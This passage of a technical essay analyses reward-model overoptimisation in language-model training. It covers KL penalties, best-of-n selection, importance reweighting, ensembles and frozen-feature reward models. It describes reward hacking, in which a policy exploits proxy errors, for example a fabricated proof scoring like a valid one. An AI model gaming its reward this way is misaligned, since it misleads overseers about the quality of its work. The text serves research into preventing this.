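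KL divergence doesn't work as a measure of distance from the data. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-n, both to reach the peak gold reward and to go past it, so the proxies didn't fail at any one distance. A policy can change in ways unrelated to quality, which adds KL without affecting the gold reward, while a small, targeted change can lower the gold reward a lot. The two methods looked more alike when the researchers plotted gold reward against proxy reward.

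Responses selected by best-of-n also fall into all three categories of unfamiliar input at once. Every candidate comes from the policy that wrote the responses compared to train the proxy, so the best of 60,000 is a rare input. As a group, the selected responses are OOD because their distribution is very different from that of the policy's ordinary responses. They are also mildly adversarial because the proxy's errors affect which responses are selected.

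Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, propose a cause of reward hacking that doesn't require inputs far from the training data. According to their Proxy Compression Hypothesis, a single score can't capture everything people care about, so the proxy gives the same score to responses of very different value. A fabricated proof that closely resembles proofs in the training data might score the same as a valid one, and optimisation then favours whichever is easier to produce. However, the hypothesis also includes poor extrapolation where training data are sparse, so it would be hard to find a failure it couldn't explain.

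### What each remedy assumes

The most common remedy is to penalise KL divergence from the initial policy, on the assumption that the reward model gets worse as the policy moves away. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the penalty gave a higher proxy reward at a given KL but no higher gold reward. It had much the same effect as stopping training early, though they warn that this result may depend on the training settings.

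A KL penalty can fail completely if errors have a heavy enough tail. Suppose the chance that a response's error exceeds v is 1/v², whatever its quality. Errors above a million then have a probability of 10⁻¹². A policy that writes such a response once in every 1,000 answers, and otherwise behaves as before, has a KL divergence of only 0.02. Its average proxy reward rises by at least 1,000, but its average quality doesn't change. With normally distributed errors, the same KL could raise the average error by no more than 0.2 standard deviations. Real reward models have bounded scores, so this is an extreme case, but a small KL still guarantees little unless large errors are extremely rare.

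Fresh comparisons of the current policy's responses address the shift more directly. Gao and colleagues estimate the benefit by splitting a distance d into k equal stages, with a new reward model for each. If α and β stay the same and the distances add up, the total gold reward is

k × (d/k)(α − β log(d/k)) = d(α − β log d + β log k)

The gain over a single stage is βd log k. The α term is unchanged, so the loss from ordinary selection on errors remains. New comparisons should help both local and non-local learners, so we couldn't use an improvement to determine which kind a reward model is. The comparisons also have to contain the right contrasts. For example, more pairs in which both answers are in Welsh would not correct an arbitrary preference for Welsh.

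Ackermann and colleagues try to correct the reward model without new labels. They retrain it on the old comparisons, giving each one the weight

π(y₊)π(y₋) / (π₀(y₊)π₀(y₋))

Importance weighting counts a pair of responses four times as much if the current policy is twice as likely as the initial one to write each response. This assumes that the reward model has to balance accuracy across regions and should now favour the region where the current policy's responses lie. A machine with a narrow local kernel would gain little from the weighting, because its predictions near the new responses already depend mostly on the nearest comparisons.

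They first tested the idea on a toy problem with two-dimensional actions and a reward model of four hidden units. As the policy moved, the reward model became less accurate and the true reward began to fall, but reweighting made it rise again. With language models, the full method raised the share of summaries that the gold model scored above a reference summary from 62.9% to 73.6% for a policy with 1 billion weights.

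But the language experiments provide little evidence about the importance weights themselves. To keep the weights from varying too much, Ackermann and colleagues raised them to the power 0.001, which turns a weight of a million into 1.014. They also changed the KL penalty to measure divergence from the previous stage's policy. In a separate comparison, that change alone raised the success rate from 59.6% to 67.5%, while the full method reached 71.7%. About two-thirds of the improvement therefore came without retraining the reward model.

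Ensembles train several reward models on the same comparisons and lower a response's reward when the models disagree, for example by taking the lowest score. This helps only when the models make different mistakes. In the linear example, four models might start with weights of 0.3, −0.2, 0.1 and −0.4 for Welsh. They would disagree about a Welsh answer, and taking the lowest score would remove any undeserved bonus. But all four would learn the same weight for length, so the inaccurate 2,000-word answer would still get its 10 points. Coste et al. (2024) found that ensembles help to mitigate overoptimisation, and Eisenstein et al. (2023) concluded in *Helping or Herding?* that they don't eliminate it. We would expect this if some errors come from directions that the comparisons don't constrain and others from patterns that every model extends in the same way.

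Another approach is to protect the reward model's existing features. A reward model starts out as a language model with a broad knowledge of text, and training it on a limited set of comparisons could distort its features to fit accidents of that set. To prevent this, developers can penalise the loss of its original abilities or leave most of the network unchanged. In *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics*, Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026) freeze the language-model part during reinforcement learning and update only the scoring layers, which also receive the policy's internal features. This raised the policy's win rate on a standard set of chatbot questions by 5.2 to 8.0 percentage points.

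Huang and colleagues also report that responses with similar features in the policy tend to get similar rewards. This is consistent with a smoothness prior in feature space, but also with a linear score, since the difference between two linear scores is ⟨u, h − h'⟩, which is small when h and h' are close. The finding therefore doesn't show whether the reward model is local or extrapolates linearly.

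Their updates also use no new human judgements. For each prompt, the method trains on the responses that the reward model already scores highest and lowest, as the preferred and rejected responses respectively. If the highest-scoring response is a persuasive mistake, the method still trains on it as the preferred one.
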